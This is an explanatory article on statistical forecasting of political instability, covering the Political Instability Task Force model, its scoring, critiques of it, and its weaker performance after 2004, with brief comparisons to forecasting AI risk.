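# Structural models and detailed indicators in forecasting political instability and AI risk

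## What do structural models and detailed indicators try to forecast, and how are they scored?

Political instability forecasting tries to estimate which countries will fall into civil war, lose an elected government to a coup, or stop functioning as states. Governments and aid agencies want these estimates because diplomacy, peacekeeping and relief take time to arrange. For decades they relied on experts who knew a single country or region well. Since the 1990s researchers have also built statistical forecasts, which follow two approaches. One rates countries by conditions that change slowly, such as type of government and poverty. Its best-known product is the model of the State Failure Task Force, a CIA-funded research group later renamed the Political Instability Task Force. The other approach closely tracks local conditions, events and news for signs that trouble is near. People who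 try to forecast harm from artificial intelligence face a similar choice between general arguments about how advanced systems will behave and measurements of existing systems.

### What counts as instability

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) gives the Task Force's definition of instability, which covers three kinds of event. The first is civil war, defined as a conflict involving state forces that kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. The second is "adverse regime change", a sudden loss of authority by a country's central institutions or their replacement by more radical or undemocratic ones. This includes the overthrow of a democracy, even by a bloodless coup, and the collapse of a state, as in Somalia in the early 1990s. The third is mass killing, either genocide or politicide, which is the killing of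 a group for its political opposition. Peaceful change does not count, however large, so the definition excludes Spain's move to democracy after Franco and the negotiated division of Czechoslovakia.

Coders need more precise rules than these. Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *PITF*, the Task Force's coding guide, use the Polity score, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy. They count a fall of six or more points within three years as an adverse regime change, but concede that any such threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". About 15% of the cases they examine fall within two points of the threshold, and they review those individually. The death threshold is arbitrary too, so a war that kills 900 people does not appear in the data. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) argues that forecasters should estimate how many people will die, because dividing death counts into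 "conflict" and "no conflict" is artificial. It also acknowledges that no standard measure is yet suitable for scoring such forecasts, and most of the field still works with yes-or-no outcomes.

The most important outcome here is onset, the start of instability in a previously stable country. Dating an onset takes care because wars, coups and massacres tend to come together. Of the 141 episodes that Goldstone and colleagues found between 1955 and 2003, 71 combined several types of event. They therefore merge events less than five years apart into one episode, count only its beginning as an onset, and leave the country out of the forecast while the episode lasts. Onsets make up 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years in their data, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

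Leaving out ongoing episodes makes the task much harder. This is deliberate, because a country at war this month will probably be at war next month, and forecasting that takes no skill. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) describes past deaths in an area and its surroundings as one of the most reliable predictors of future deaths. A forecast that a war will continue can use that record, but a forecast of onset in a peaceful country has no recent deaths to draw on. Combining the two can make a model look better than it is. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017) point out in *The shape of things to come* that when a study scores its model on every month of conflict, readers cannot tell how well it predicts new wars as opposed to wars already under way. They therefore model beginnings and endings separately.

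Some onsets are far easier to forecast than others. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) counts any death from armed conflict as an onset if the previous month had none, a much lower threshold than the Task Force's. This rule gives 2,112 onsets. Right after fighting stops, the risk that it starts again is close to 40%. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is around 0.2%. Almost 90% of the onsets fall within two years of the previous conflict, so most are relapses that any informed observer would have feared. The paper's "hard problem" is forecasting outbreaks in countries with no recent violence. The Task Force's five-year rule excludes quick relapses, so its onsets are closer to the hard problem.

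Forecasts may also have a limit that better data cannot remove. An onset usually needs both a fragile country and a trigger, such as an assassination, a rigged election or an economic crisis. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, argues that nobody can foresee the trigger. If that is right, forecasts should do well for very stable countries, where no trigger matters, fairly well for the most fragile, where almost any trigger is enough, and worst for those in between. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is over whether triggers can be foreseen, since close monitoring helps only if some warning comes before the event.

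### Slow conditions and close detail

A structural model bases its forecast on conditions that change slowly. *Forecasting Civil Wars* lists regime type, income per person, natural resources and rough terrain as the usual ones. The reasoning behind them is causal. For example, a poor state has a weak army and few services to offer, and mountains give rebels somewhere to hide.

Such a model separates countries well and moments badly, and the reason is arithmetic. Predictive Heuristics' *The right kind of variance* (2014), a blog post on conflict forecasting, starts from Denmark and Mauritania, which nobody would give the same chance of civil war. Wealth and regime type are enough to tell them apart. They are not enough to pick the year in which Mauritania is in danger, because they hardly move from one year to the next. The post splits the variation of each predictor into two parts. If x is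 the value for one country in one period, then

total variation = Σ(x − country mean)² + Σ(country mean − world mean)²

where both sums run over all countries and periods. The first sum is change over time within countries, and the second is difference between countries. For GDP per person nearly everything falls into the second. Country averages spread around the world mean of $10,684 with a standard deviation of $15,400, while a typical country's figure grows by about 2% a year, give or take six points. The mountainous share of a country's land has no variation over time at all. A model that contained nothing else would give the same forecast every year.

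A granular indicator is a detailed measurement of one place, short period or system. Many granular indicators of conflict come from event data, which are dated records of who did what to whom, usually coded from news reports. For example, a researcher can count the armed attacks by rebels on a government in each month. These counts vary within countries as well as between them, so in principle they can help forecast timing. But according to the same post, variation alone doesn't make an indicator useful, because random noise also varies a great deal and forecasts nothing.

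A measurement can be detailed in space but not in time, or the reverse. A map of roads or land cover may be exact to the kilometre but stay the same for years, so it can show which district is exposed but not when. A monthly count of protests for a whole country can show when unrest rises but not which districts it affects. Some data are detailed in both, but a finer grid makes the event being forecast rarer. Schincariol uses monthly observations of grid cells about 55 kilometres across, and only 0.2% of those observations contain any deaths.

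In debates about AI, the closest equivalent of a structural model is a broad theoretical argument for or against risk, based on general premises about goals, incentives or computing power. Detailed indicators include capability indicators, which measure what an AI system can do, such as its benchmark score or the length of task it can finish. They also include deployment indicators, such as usage records and incident reports, which measure how people use the systems and what happens when they do.

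### Scoring a forecast

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher builds a model on past data and applies it to 1,000 later country-years. The model uses each country's conditions in one year to score its risk of an onset two years later. This two-year gap between the information and the event is called the lead time. The researcher flags the 200 country-years with the highest scores and waits to see what happens.

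| | Onset followed | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 796 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This is an out-of-sample test, because none of these country-years went into building the model. Onsets are few and possible predictors are many, so a researcher with enough variables can always find a combination that fits the recorded onsets, coincidences included. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013) recommends forecasting as a guard against this over-fitting. A true forecast is a stricter test. Hegre, Nygård and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on forecasting in peace research, reserve the word for outcomes that have not yet happened. A researcher who tests a model on held-back past years already knows how they ended, and may let that knowledge shape the model.

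The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, close to the real figure for the Task Force's onsets. Recall is the share of actual onsets that the model flagged, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of stable cases that it flagged by mistake, which is 184 of 980, or about 19%. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which an onset followed, which is 16 of 200, or 8%. Weather forecasters call the other 92% of warnings, which were wrong, the false alarm *ratio*, a term easily confused with the false alarm *rate*.

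AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen onset has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-onset, so it does not depend on where the researcher draws the line between flagged and unflagged cases. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1 (Saito and Rehmsmeier 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). The table is enough to estimate AUC roughly. If each onset is paired with each non-onset, the onset was flagged and the non-onset was not in 65% of pairs (0.80 × 0.81). In another 31%, both were flagged or neither was. Counting those ties as half a success brings the total to about 0.81.

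The invented model could be called "80% accurate" in four senses. Its recall is 80%. It was right in 812 of 1,000 cases, or 81%. Goldstone defines accuracy as the average of the share of onsets that the model flagged and the share of stable countries that it didn't flag, which gives 80.6%. Parus Analytics, in a set of slides on conflict forecasting, uses "80% to 85% accuracy" to mean an AUC of around 0.8. Newspaper readers will probably take the phrase to mean that a flagged country has an 80% chance of collapse, when the chance is actually 8%.

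The share of cases called correctly is the worst of these measures, because a forecaster who always says "stable" is right in 98% of cases without ever giving a warning. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2% correct. Gilbert called Finley's reasoning a "serious fallacy" because it treated a correct "no tornado" as no easier than a correct "tornado". Finley's forecasts still had skill, since they caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have caught none.

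Goldstone's average avoids this trap, since a forecaster who always says "stable" scores only 50% on it. But it doesn't show how many warnings will be false, because that depends on the base rate. In the invented example, the odds of an onset before a flag are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false alarm rate, 0.80 / 0.188, or about 4.3. The new odds are 4.3 to 49, which gives the same 8% precision as before. In a group where one case in four is an onset, the same recall and false alarm rate give a precision of 59%, though the model is no better at telling the cases apart. Researchers often build their models on samples like this, with most of the stable cases removed, so precision measured on such a sample can greatly overstate how many warnings would come true.

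The same dependence makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) tests how well large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, forecast escalation in five countries with armed conflicts. They forecast whether deaths in the next 14 days will exceed the recent two-week level by more than 30%, which happened in 21% of the test cases. Random warnings would therefore have a precision of about 21%, higher than the invented model's 8%, even though 8% is four times what random warnings would achieve on that model's own cases. Interpreting a score requires knowing the base rate, the lead time and the exact event being forecast.

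A precision of 8% may be high enough to act on, and the researcher could raise it by flagging fewer cases. Suppose only the 50 highest scores count as warnings, and 8 of them are onsets. Precision doubles to 16%, but recall halves to 40%, so the model misses 12 of the 20 onsets. The share of cases called correctly still rises to almost 95%. The better threshold depends on how much worse a missed war is than a wasted effort at prevention, and Mueller and Rauh build their framework around that trade-off. If prevention works half the time, then at a precision of 8% it takes 25 interventions on average to stop one onset. That is well worth doing if an intervention means sending a mediator, but perhaps not if it means sending troops.

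## How did the state-failure task force build its model, and how well did it first do?

The US government set up the Task Force in 1994 at the request of Vice President Al Gore. Academics did the work as consultants to the CIA. According to Marshall's *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* (2008), they aimed to anticipate serious instability in particular countries two years ahead. Marshall, a member since 1998, attributes the project's low public profile largely to the fact that the CIA managed it. By 2008 the Task Force had not published its findings in a major professional journal. George Mason University housed the data and analysis until Goldstone left the Task Force in 2012, according to the university's *Political Instability Task Force* page.

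The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng were the first outside scholars to check the forecasts. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a data set of 1,231 variables, many of them recoded versions of others. It covered countries with at least half a million people, except the United States, which the government required the Task Force to leave out. King and Zeng called these the best and most carefully collected data on state failure, but they concluded that the Task Force's forecasts gave probabilities that were far too high, that its estimates of what causes failure were biased, and that it had exaggerated how well its models performed.

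Most of the trouble came from the way the Task Force sampled its cases. Failures are so rare that collecting data on every peaceful country-year wastes effort, so the Task Force took all the failures and a small random selection of stable cases. Epidemiologists study rare diseases in the same way. King and Zeng accepted the method itself, estimating in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) that it can save up to 99% of data collection costs. But such samples inflate predicted probabilities as well as precision. With one failure for every three stable cases, a model with no other information about a country will put its risk at 25%, when the true figure is below 2%. Researchers have to correct for this before they publish a probability, and the Task Force had not.

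The size of the error is clearest in the threshold. The Task Force predicted failure for any country that scored above 0.26, which looks like a 26% chance but is about 1.6% after King and Zeng's correction. A forecaster who warns when the probability of failure exceeds p treats a missed failure as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng suspected that the Task Force intended a ratio of 3, which corresponds to a 25% threshold, but at 1.6% the ratio is about 60. King and Zeng added that people living in the countries at risk might think even 60 too low.

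The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, here about 21, so it leaves the ranking of countries unchanged. The Task Force could therefore have been right about which countries were in most danger but badly wrong about the size of the risk. King and Zeng also improved the ranking by averaging the forecasts of 13 neural networks, which allow the effect of one variable to depend on the values of the others. They rated this their second most important improvement, after the correction for sampling.

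### Matching onsets to stable cases

The Task Force published the model that made its reputation in 2010, in the article that gives its definition of instability. Goldstone and colleagues identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 and used 117 of them. The other 24 began too early, or in countries too newly independent, for reliable data to exist from two years before the onset. Adding the newly independent countries, with data from after independence, did not significantly change the results.

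The task force matched each onset of instability to three stable country-years, chosen at random from the same region and year. For a country in sub-Saharan Africa with an onset in 1969, it drew three countries from the region that had been free of instability from at least 1965 to 1971. It compared conditions in all four countries in 1967. Without the matching, most of the stable cases would have come from calmer parts of the world. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 of the 141 episodes, so a model could have scored well just from a country's continent.

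There were 351 stable cases for the 117 onsets. The researchers drew the stable cases three times and kept only models that worked on all three sets. The samples made the task easier than real forecasting in one respect, because a stable case had to remain stable for four years after the year of observation. This rule excluded countries that became unstable three years later, which are hard to classify.

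The statistical method was conditional logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression adds up the effects of several variables to get the logarithm of the odds of an event. The conditional version gives each matched group its own constant:

ln(odds of onset) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here a stands for everything that the countries in one region and year have in common, the x's are the country's conditions, and the b's measure how much each condition matters. If a group contains one onset, the chance that it happened in country i is

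exp(b₁x₁ᵢ + b₂x₂ᵢ + …) / Σ exp(b₁x₁ⱼ + b₂x₂ⱼ + …)

where the sum runs over all the countries in the group. The constant a appears in every term and cancels out. The method therefore shows how a country compares with its neighbours in the same year, but it can't give the absolute risk of any of them.

### Four variables

The final model has only four variables, and the most powerful is regime type. Earlier studies had mostly used the Polity score, or split it into autocracies, democracies and a middle group called "anocracies". Very different governments can end up with the same middling score, and the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* itself calls the middle of the scale "somewhat muddled". Goldstone and colleagues went back to two of the components from which coders build the score: how a country chooses its chief executive, and how openly people can compete for political influence.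 From these they made five types:

- Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, have no real contest for the top office and suppress participation.
- Partial autocracies have one of these freedoms in some degree but lack the other. Singapore held competitive elections but tightly controlled participation, while Jordan allowed participation but did not put the chief executive to a competitive vote.
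- Partial democracies without factionalism choose their leaders in competitive elections, but the elections or the freedom to take part fall short in some way.
- Partial democracies with factionalism have the same shortcomings, and their politics is also a winner-take-all struggle between hostile blocs. Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup are the article's examples.
- Full democracies, such as Costa Rica and the rich Western countries, have free elections and open, well-established participation.

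The second variable is infant mortality relative to that year's world average, so that a country's rating doesn't improve just because infant deaths are falling everywhere. It roughly measures both poverty and how well a government looks after its people. King and Zeng mention Cuba, where the health minister chaired a meeting on each infant death and the rate was lower than in the United States. The third variable is whether a country borders four or more states with major armed conflicts. The fourth is whether the state severely discriminates, politically or economically, against at least one minority. All four come from data that other organisations update every year. Goldstone regards this as a practical strength, since a model that needs detailed figures can't be used for countries that don't produce them.

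The table below gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 6 means that the odds of an onset two years later are 6 times as high when the condition is present, with the other variables held constant. The odds ratios for regime types are relative to full autocracies.

| Condition | All onsets | 95% interval | Civil wars | Adverse regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16 | 7.0 | 17 |
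| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 13.5–101 | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.2–18 | 2.7* | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 0.7–10 | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| Infant mortality (75th against 25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9–15 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Four or more neighbours in conflict | 22.0 | 3.4–142 | 16.7 | 1.1* |
| State-led discrimination | 1.93 | 1.1–3.5 | 3.2 | 0.6* |

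\* Not statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no effect.

Because the model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, odds ratios multiply. If a partial democracy with factionalism also discriminates against a minority, its odds of an onset are 36.9 × 1.93, or about 71, times those of a full autocracy that does not discriminate, in the same region and year and with the same infant mortality. An onset may still be unlikely. If the autocracy's risk were 0.1%, an invented figure, the factional democracy's would be about 6.6%. The probability is much higher in a matched group where exactly one country is known to have had an onset. If the group contains one factional democracy and three full autocracies, alike in everything else, the model gives a chance of 36.9/39.9, or 92%, that the onset was in the factional democracy.

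Some of these estimates are unreliable. Only 11 onsets happened in countries with four or more neighbours in conflict, which is why the interval for that variable runs from 3.4 to 142. The researchers had tried other thresholds and ways of counting neighbours, and kept this one because it gave the most accurate model, so some of its apparent strength may be luck.

The figure of 157 for adverse regime changes has a different problem, which is that full autocracies are stable partly by definition. Most of these events are falls of at least six points on the Polity scale, and a country already near the bottom cannot fall that far. Full democracies are a fairer comparison because they have the furthest to fall. Factional democracies still have about 45 times their odds of an adverse regime change and about 14 times their odds of an onset of any kind, though these ratios are less than half as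 large as those against full autocracies.

### The test on 1995–2004

Goldstone and colleagues set the threshold for classifying the matched cases as "onset" or "stable" so that the model's error rate was about the same for both groups. The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. For adverse regime changes alone, it correctly classified 88% of each group.

They then ranked every country in the world, which is closer to what a government would want. For this they re-estimated the model with ordinary logistic regression, using constants for each region, and imagined an analyst working in 1994. The analyst estimates the model on data up to that year and ranks countries for 1995 by their conditions in 1993. A year later the analyst adds the data for 1995, re-estimates the model and ranks countries for 1996, and so on to 2004. The exercise left out countries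 with ongoing instability and those less than two years old. That left 1,246 country-years, of which only 200 had been in the matched samples. These are the results when the top fifth of each year's ranking counts as flagged:

| | Onset followed | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top fifth) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

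The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, a recall of 86%, and 233 of the 1,225 stable country-years, a false alarm rate of 19%. Onsets occurred in 1.7% of all 1,246 country-years (the base rate) and in 7.2% of the 251 that were flagged (the precision). The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false alarm rate, was about 4.5, so a flag raised the odds of an onset from 1:58 to 1:13.

In an average year, the analyst would have had a list of about 25 flagged countries, of which just under two had an onset. The absence of a flag was more informative, and the model was very good at identifying countries the analyst did not need to worry about. Only 3 of the 995 unflagged country-years (0.3%) had an onset, so a flagged country was about 24 times as likely to have one as an unflagged country.

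The 233 false alarms included repeated flags for the same countries. Infant mortality and regime type change slowly, so a country that the model flagged one year was usually flagged again the next. A country flagged for six years before a war would count as five false alarms and one success. Such early warnings were useless for planning an evacuation, but they might have helped someone planning a ten-year aid programme.

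Fourteen of the 21 onsets fell in the top tenth of the model's ranking, and none in the bottom two fifths. Assuming each onset sat in the middle of its band, the AUC is roughly 0.88. The authors had already seen most of these onsets when they chose the variables, which is one reason to doubt that the test was fully out-of-sample. The model later did worse. The cleanest evidence comes from just four onsets, which came to light only in a later update of the data. The model had placed three of them in the top fifth.

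In the matched samples, 87% of the cases in the highest tenth of risk scores had an onset two years later. In a 2008 paper for policymakers, Goldstone rounded this to 90% and cited it as a sign that the model predicts crises fairly accurately in the countries at highest risk. But a quarter of the matched cases were onsets, a much higher share than among all country-years, which inflates the figure. King and Zeng had found the same problem in the early reports. Correcting for the true base rate brings 87% down to about 26%. In the 1995–2004 test, which covered all eligible countries, the top tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%.

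### Rival models and extra variables

Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a separate, complicated model for each kind of instability, but almost nothing they added to the four variables helped. They tried income per person, economic growth, inflation, inequality, oil exports, ethnic diversity, the share of young people in the population and mountainous terrain, among many others, and none was significant once the four were in the model. Neural networks did not forecast substantially better than simple regression. This seems to conflict with King and Zeng's finding, although they used an earlier version of the Task Force's data and variables. A richer model has more room to improve forecasts when the variables are poorly chosen, which may explain the difference.

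The rejected variables may still be relevant. Poor countries have high infant mortality, so income adds little to a model that already includes infant mortality. Marshall reports that many of the Task Force's indicators rise and fall together and are "largely interchangeable". The members chose among them partly for reliability and partly for how easily they could be explained to policymakers. The article's main conclusion, that political institutions and not economic conditions are the most important predictors, therefore goes further than its results. Regime type was the strongest variable, but the model also included infant mortality, a stand-in for poverty. The article also lists "high income" among the conditions for stability, although the model has no income variable.

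Their most direct comparison was with the civil war model that the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published in 2003. Fearon and Laitin argued that wars begin where the state is too weak to put down rebels, and their variables include income, population, mountains, oil and the middle range of the Polity score. Goldstone and colleagues ran both sets of variables on the same 115 onsets and 335 stable cases:

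| | Fearon and Laitin's variables | Task Force model |
|---|---|---|
| All onsets classified correctly | 71.3% | 81.7% |
| Stable cases classified correctly | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| Civil war onsets classified correctly | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Adverse regime changes classified correctly | 79.2% | 87.5% |

Fearon and Laitin had built their model for civil wars, so Goldstone and colleagues expected it to do best on those, but it did worst on them. Only its income, population and regime type variables were significant two years before an onset. Mountainous terrain, which doesn't change, made almost no difference.

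In *Racing Horses*, a critique of how political scientists compare forecasts, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) objected that the article gave no confidence intervals for these percentages, so readers could not tell whether the gap might be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats every case as independent gives intervals for the onsets of 63–80% for Fearon and Laitin's model and 75–89% for the Task Force's, which overlap. The intervals for the more numerous stable cases, 66–76% and 78–86%, do not overlap, so the gap is probably real. But the Task Force had chosen its variables for their accuracy on these same cases, while Fearon and Laitin had chosen theirs for a different purpose and on other data, so some of the Task Force's ten-point lead must come from that advantage.

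When the researchers used only sub-Saharan African cases, the model was about 85% accurate, so it can tell countries apart within one dangerous region. They also changed the lead time. The model was slightly more accurate with data from one year before the onset than from two, and it was still 75% accurate with data from four years before. The coefficients hardly changed. A country close to collapse should look different from one that is four years away, but the two look almost the same in this model, so it gives little information about timing, as one would expect from a structural model.

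### Does the factionalism code already contain violence?

The most serious objection concerns the model's strongest variable. In *The effect of political regime on civil war* (2008), the political scientist James Vreeland examined the widely cited finding that countries in the middle of the Polity scale are more prone to civil war than full democracies or full autocracies. He pointed out that the scale's coding rules describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and list rival governments and civil war as possible signs of extreme factionalism. Factional countries get middling scores, so the scale was partly measuring violence. When Vreeland removed the components that contained the factional category, the relationship disappeared.

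The objection applies even more strongly to the Task Force's model, which treats factionalism as a separate category. If coders call a country factional because its people are already fighting, the model uses a small conflict to forecast a larger one.

Goldstone and colleagues responded by testing whether the factionalism code was only a stand-in for unrest. They added measures of protest and political violence from a separate data set, the Banks Cross-Polity Survey, to the model. If it were, its effect should have shrunk, but neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the code captures a particular relationship among political elites, in which politics is polarised around exclusive identities or ideologies within half-democratic institutions.

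This answers the simplest version of Vreeland's objection. Other counts of riots and protests don't account for the effect, and the model excludes countries already in a full civil war. But a count of riots may miss violence that coders noticed when they judged a country's politics as a whole. In *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, Marshall and Cole, two of the Task Force's own researchers, later set out six steps from normal politics to open warfare. They placed this kind of factionalism fourth, just before militancy, and their description of that step mentions terrorist acts and a heightened risk of armed clashes. They also reviewed every factional period between 1955 and 2018 and found that nearly two-thirds led to instability. The rest were successfully managed in some way or ended in a firmer democracy.

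Hindsight in the Polity scores is harder to rule out. The Polity manual says that coders may revise recent scores in later updates, and that scores can remain tentative for up to five years after a major regime change. A coder who knows that a country collapsed in 1998 may judge its 1996 politics more factional than anyone did at the time. The imagined analyst of 1994 would not have had the revised scores, and adding a count of riots to the model would not fix this.

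Whether factionalism causes wars or is an early stage of them matters little for warning, provided that coders can recognise it in time. It matters more for the claim that a few slow conditions are enough to forecast instability. Infant mortality and discrimination are slow conditions, but coders judge factionalism each year from news and other reports of how rival political camps are behaving. Factionalism also contributes more to the forecasts than any other variable in the model.

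## Did the structural models keep working after they were published?

The Task Force's model did much worse in the decade after its test period. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 2005–2014, when there were 17 onsets of instability. The model caught 6 of them, a recall of 35.3%, compared with 18 of 21 in 1995–2004. It missed Egypt, Libya and Syria, where instability followed the mass protests of the 2011 Arab uprisings.

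A recall of 35% is only a little better than guessing. The original test flagged a fifth of the listed countries each year. Flagging a fifth at random would catch three or four of 17 onsets on average, and six or more about one time in ten. In 1995–2004, a flagged country was about 24 times as likely to have an onset as an unflagged one. If the same share of countries is flagged, 6 hits and 11 misses give a ratio of about 2.

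### Could it be bad luck?

With so few onsets in each decade, a model could have a good decade and a bad one by chance. Fisher's exact test measures how likely that is. Over the two decades together the model caught 24 onsets and missed 14. Suppose it was equally good throughout, so that only luck decided which onsets it caught. The chance that at least 18 of the 24 successes would fall among the 21 earlier onsets is then

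P = Σ C(24, k) × C(14, 21 − k) / C(38, 21), summed over k = 18 to 21

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The answer is about 0.002, or 1 in 540.

That probability is somewhat too low, because the test treats every onset as a separate event, and the Arab uprisings inspired one another. Without Egypt, Libya and Syria, the model caught 6 of 14 onsets, or 43%, and the probability rises to about 0.01. Bowlsby and colleagues also tested the model without the uprisings and found that its performance still declined.

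They also report that none of the model's core variables was statistically significant in 2005–2014. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 17 onsets are too few to estimate the effects of four variables precisely. The uncertainty of the estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of onsets, so it should be about √(117/17), or 2.6, times as large as in the published model, which used 117. By that rough calculation, discrimination and neighbouring conflicts would have lost their significance even if their effects had stayed the same, and infant mortality probably would have too. Factionalism should have remained significant, because an odds ratio of 37 is large enough to detect even with 17 onsets. Its loss of significance therefore suggests that the relationship weakened.

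### Why the first test flattered the model

The Task Force's researchers had already studied nine of the ten test years when they chose their variables. Re-estimating the effects each year from earlier data did not remove that advantage, because an analyst in 1994 would not have known to look for four neighbours in conflict or to treat factional partial democracies as a separate category.

The original article also validated the model on an unusually favorable decade, 1995–2004. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in those years. A single test period can't reveal this variation. If the researchers had tested the same variables on another ten years, they would have reported a lower score, and the later decline would have looked smaller.

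The model's uneven performance across the decades up to 2003 is a separate problem from hindsight in choosing the variables. The researchers had used onsets from all of those decades, so if hindsight were the only problem, the model should have done about equally well in each.

### What changed?

The decline has three main possible explanations: the Arab uprisings were a freak event, the model was overfitted from the beginning, or the causes of instability had changed.

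The uprisings expose a weakness in the model because they happened in autocracies, and it rates full autocracies as the safest type of government. Its strongest variable, factionalism, can't help there. The Polity coding rules do not allow factionalism in a fully institutionalised autocracy, because repression keeps opponents from organising openly. Marshall and Cole argue that the divisions still exist but are latent, which may explain why factionalism appears so fast when a repressive government begins to fail. A coder would then record factionalism only once the crisis had started, too late for a forecast made two years ahead. But this weakness accounts for only some of the misses, since the model still did badly when the uprisings were excluded.

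Over-fitting must account for part of the decline, since almost any model does worse on new cases than on those used to build it. But the variation before 2003 suggests that over-fitting is not the only cause, and Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that "the drivers of instability are not constant over time". On this view, the model may have been correct for the 1990s and stopped being correct afterwards. Their article cites the economists Milton Friedman and Robert Lucas, who worked on an earlier example of this problem. In the 1960s, unemployment seemed to fall reliably when inflation rose. Friedman argued in 1968 that this pattern would last only until people came to expect the inflation, and it did break down in the 1970s.

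It is less clear which drivers changed. The same regime code may have come to describe different kinds of countries. Marshall and Cole found that transitions to democracy outside the West were rare and usually short-lived before 1985, but have since been far more frequent and have tended to last. They also found that democracies that emerged from one-party systems have been relatively stable, while those that followed military rule have been more volatile. If the mix of half-democracies shifted between decades, their average risk would have shifted too, even if the risk for each kind stayed the same. A model with a variable for the previous regime might then have forecast better, but 17 onsets are too few to tell.

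Successful prevention could explain at most part of the model's decline. If countries flagged as dangerous received help and stayed stable, that could explain why the number of onsets the model caught fell from 18 to 6. But it can't explain why the number it missed rose from 3 to 11, because nobody had sent help to countries that weren't on the list.

If the drivers of instability do change, forecasters can't solve the problem by adding older data. Onsets from the 1960s enlarge the sample but may reflect relationships that no longer hold. A model fitted only to the last ten years avoids this, but researchers have to estimate its effects from about 20 onsets. They would also need roughly another decade of onsets to notice that a relationship had broken down, and by then another could be failing.

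Bowlsby and colleagues also warn against treating success or failure at prediction as proof for or against a causal mechanism. Goldstone and colleagues had concluded from their model's accuracy that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. Had they built the model a decade later, the same reasoning might have led them to conclude that neither matters much. Neither decade settles the question, but the later one shows that the 2010 conclusion was too general.

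### Two other models

The Task Force's model was not the only one to weaken. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (2015), by the political scientist Jay Ulfelder and Erica Chenoweth, who later co-wrote the re-test, compared four theories for forecasting mass campaigns that rely on protest and strikes. Grievance theories hold that people rise up because they are badly off or badly treated. Modernisation theory points to economic and social development, resource mobilisation theory to people's ability to organise, and political opportunity theory to openings in the political system.

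Chenoweth and Ulfelder turned each of four theories into a short list of variables and tested the resulting models on cases not used to estimate them. They scored the models with AUC and a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident wrong forecasts most heavily. The political opportunity model did best, and the grievances and resources models also had some value. They then combined the strongest variables from all four theories to forecast uprisings for 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that explanations should put more weight on agency, meaning what activists and governments choose to do, and less on structure.

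These forecasts covered the Arab uprisings, so the poor results might have come from one bad period. The re-test makes this less likely. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model and in a model of armed conflict from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The PRIO model is particularly useful because its developers published forecasts for decades ahead and later checked them against what happened.

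### Forecasts made in advance

PRIO's researchers made their forecasts public in 2011 and described them in a journal article in 2013. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) classified each country in each year as having no armed conflict, minor conflict or major conflict, with 1,000 deaths in a year as the line between minor and major. It used data for 1970–2009 to estimate the chance that a country moves from one category to another, given its population, infant mortality, age structure, education, oil dependence, ethnic divisions and neighbourhood.

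To look further ahead, they simulated the future one year at a time. For conditions that change slowly, they used existing projections, such as the United Nations' population forecasts. For conflict, they drew each country's next state at random, according to the estimated probabilities, and fed the result into the following year, so a simulated war in 2015 raised the risk in 2016 for both that country and its neighbours. They ran the simulation many times, and a country's forecast probability of war in a given year is the share of runs in which it is at war that year.

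Hegre and colleagues used simulations to forecast that the share of countries with an internal armed conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. They expected an especially strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa. Wars broke out in Libya and Syria in the year they published those forecasts.

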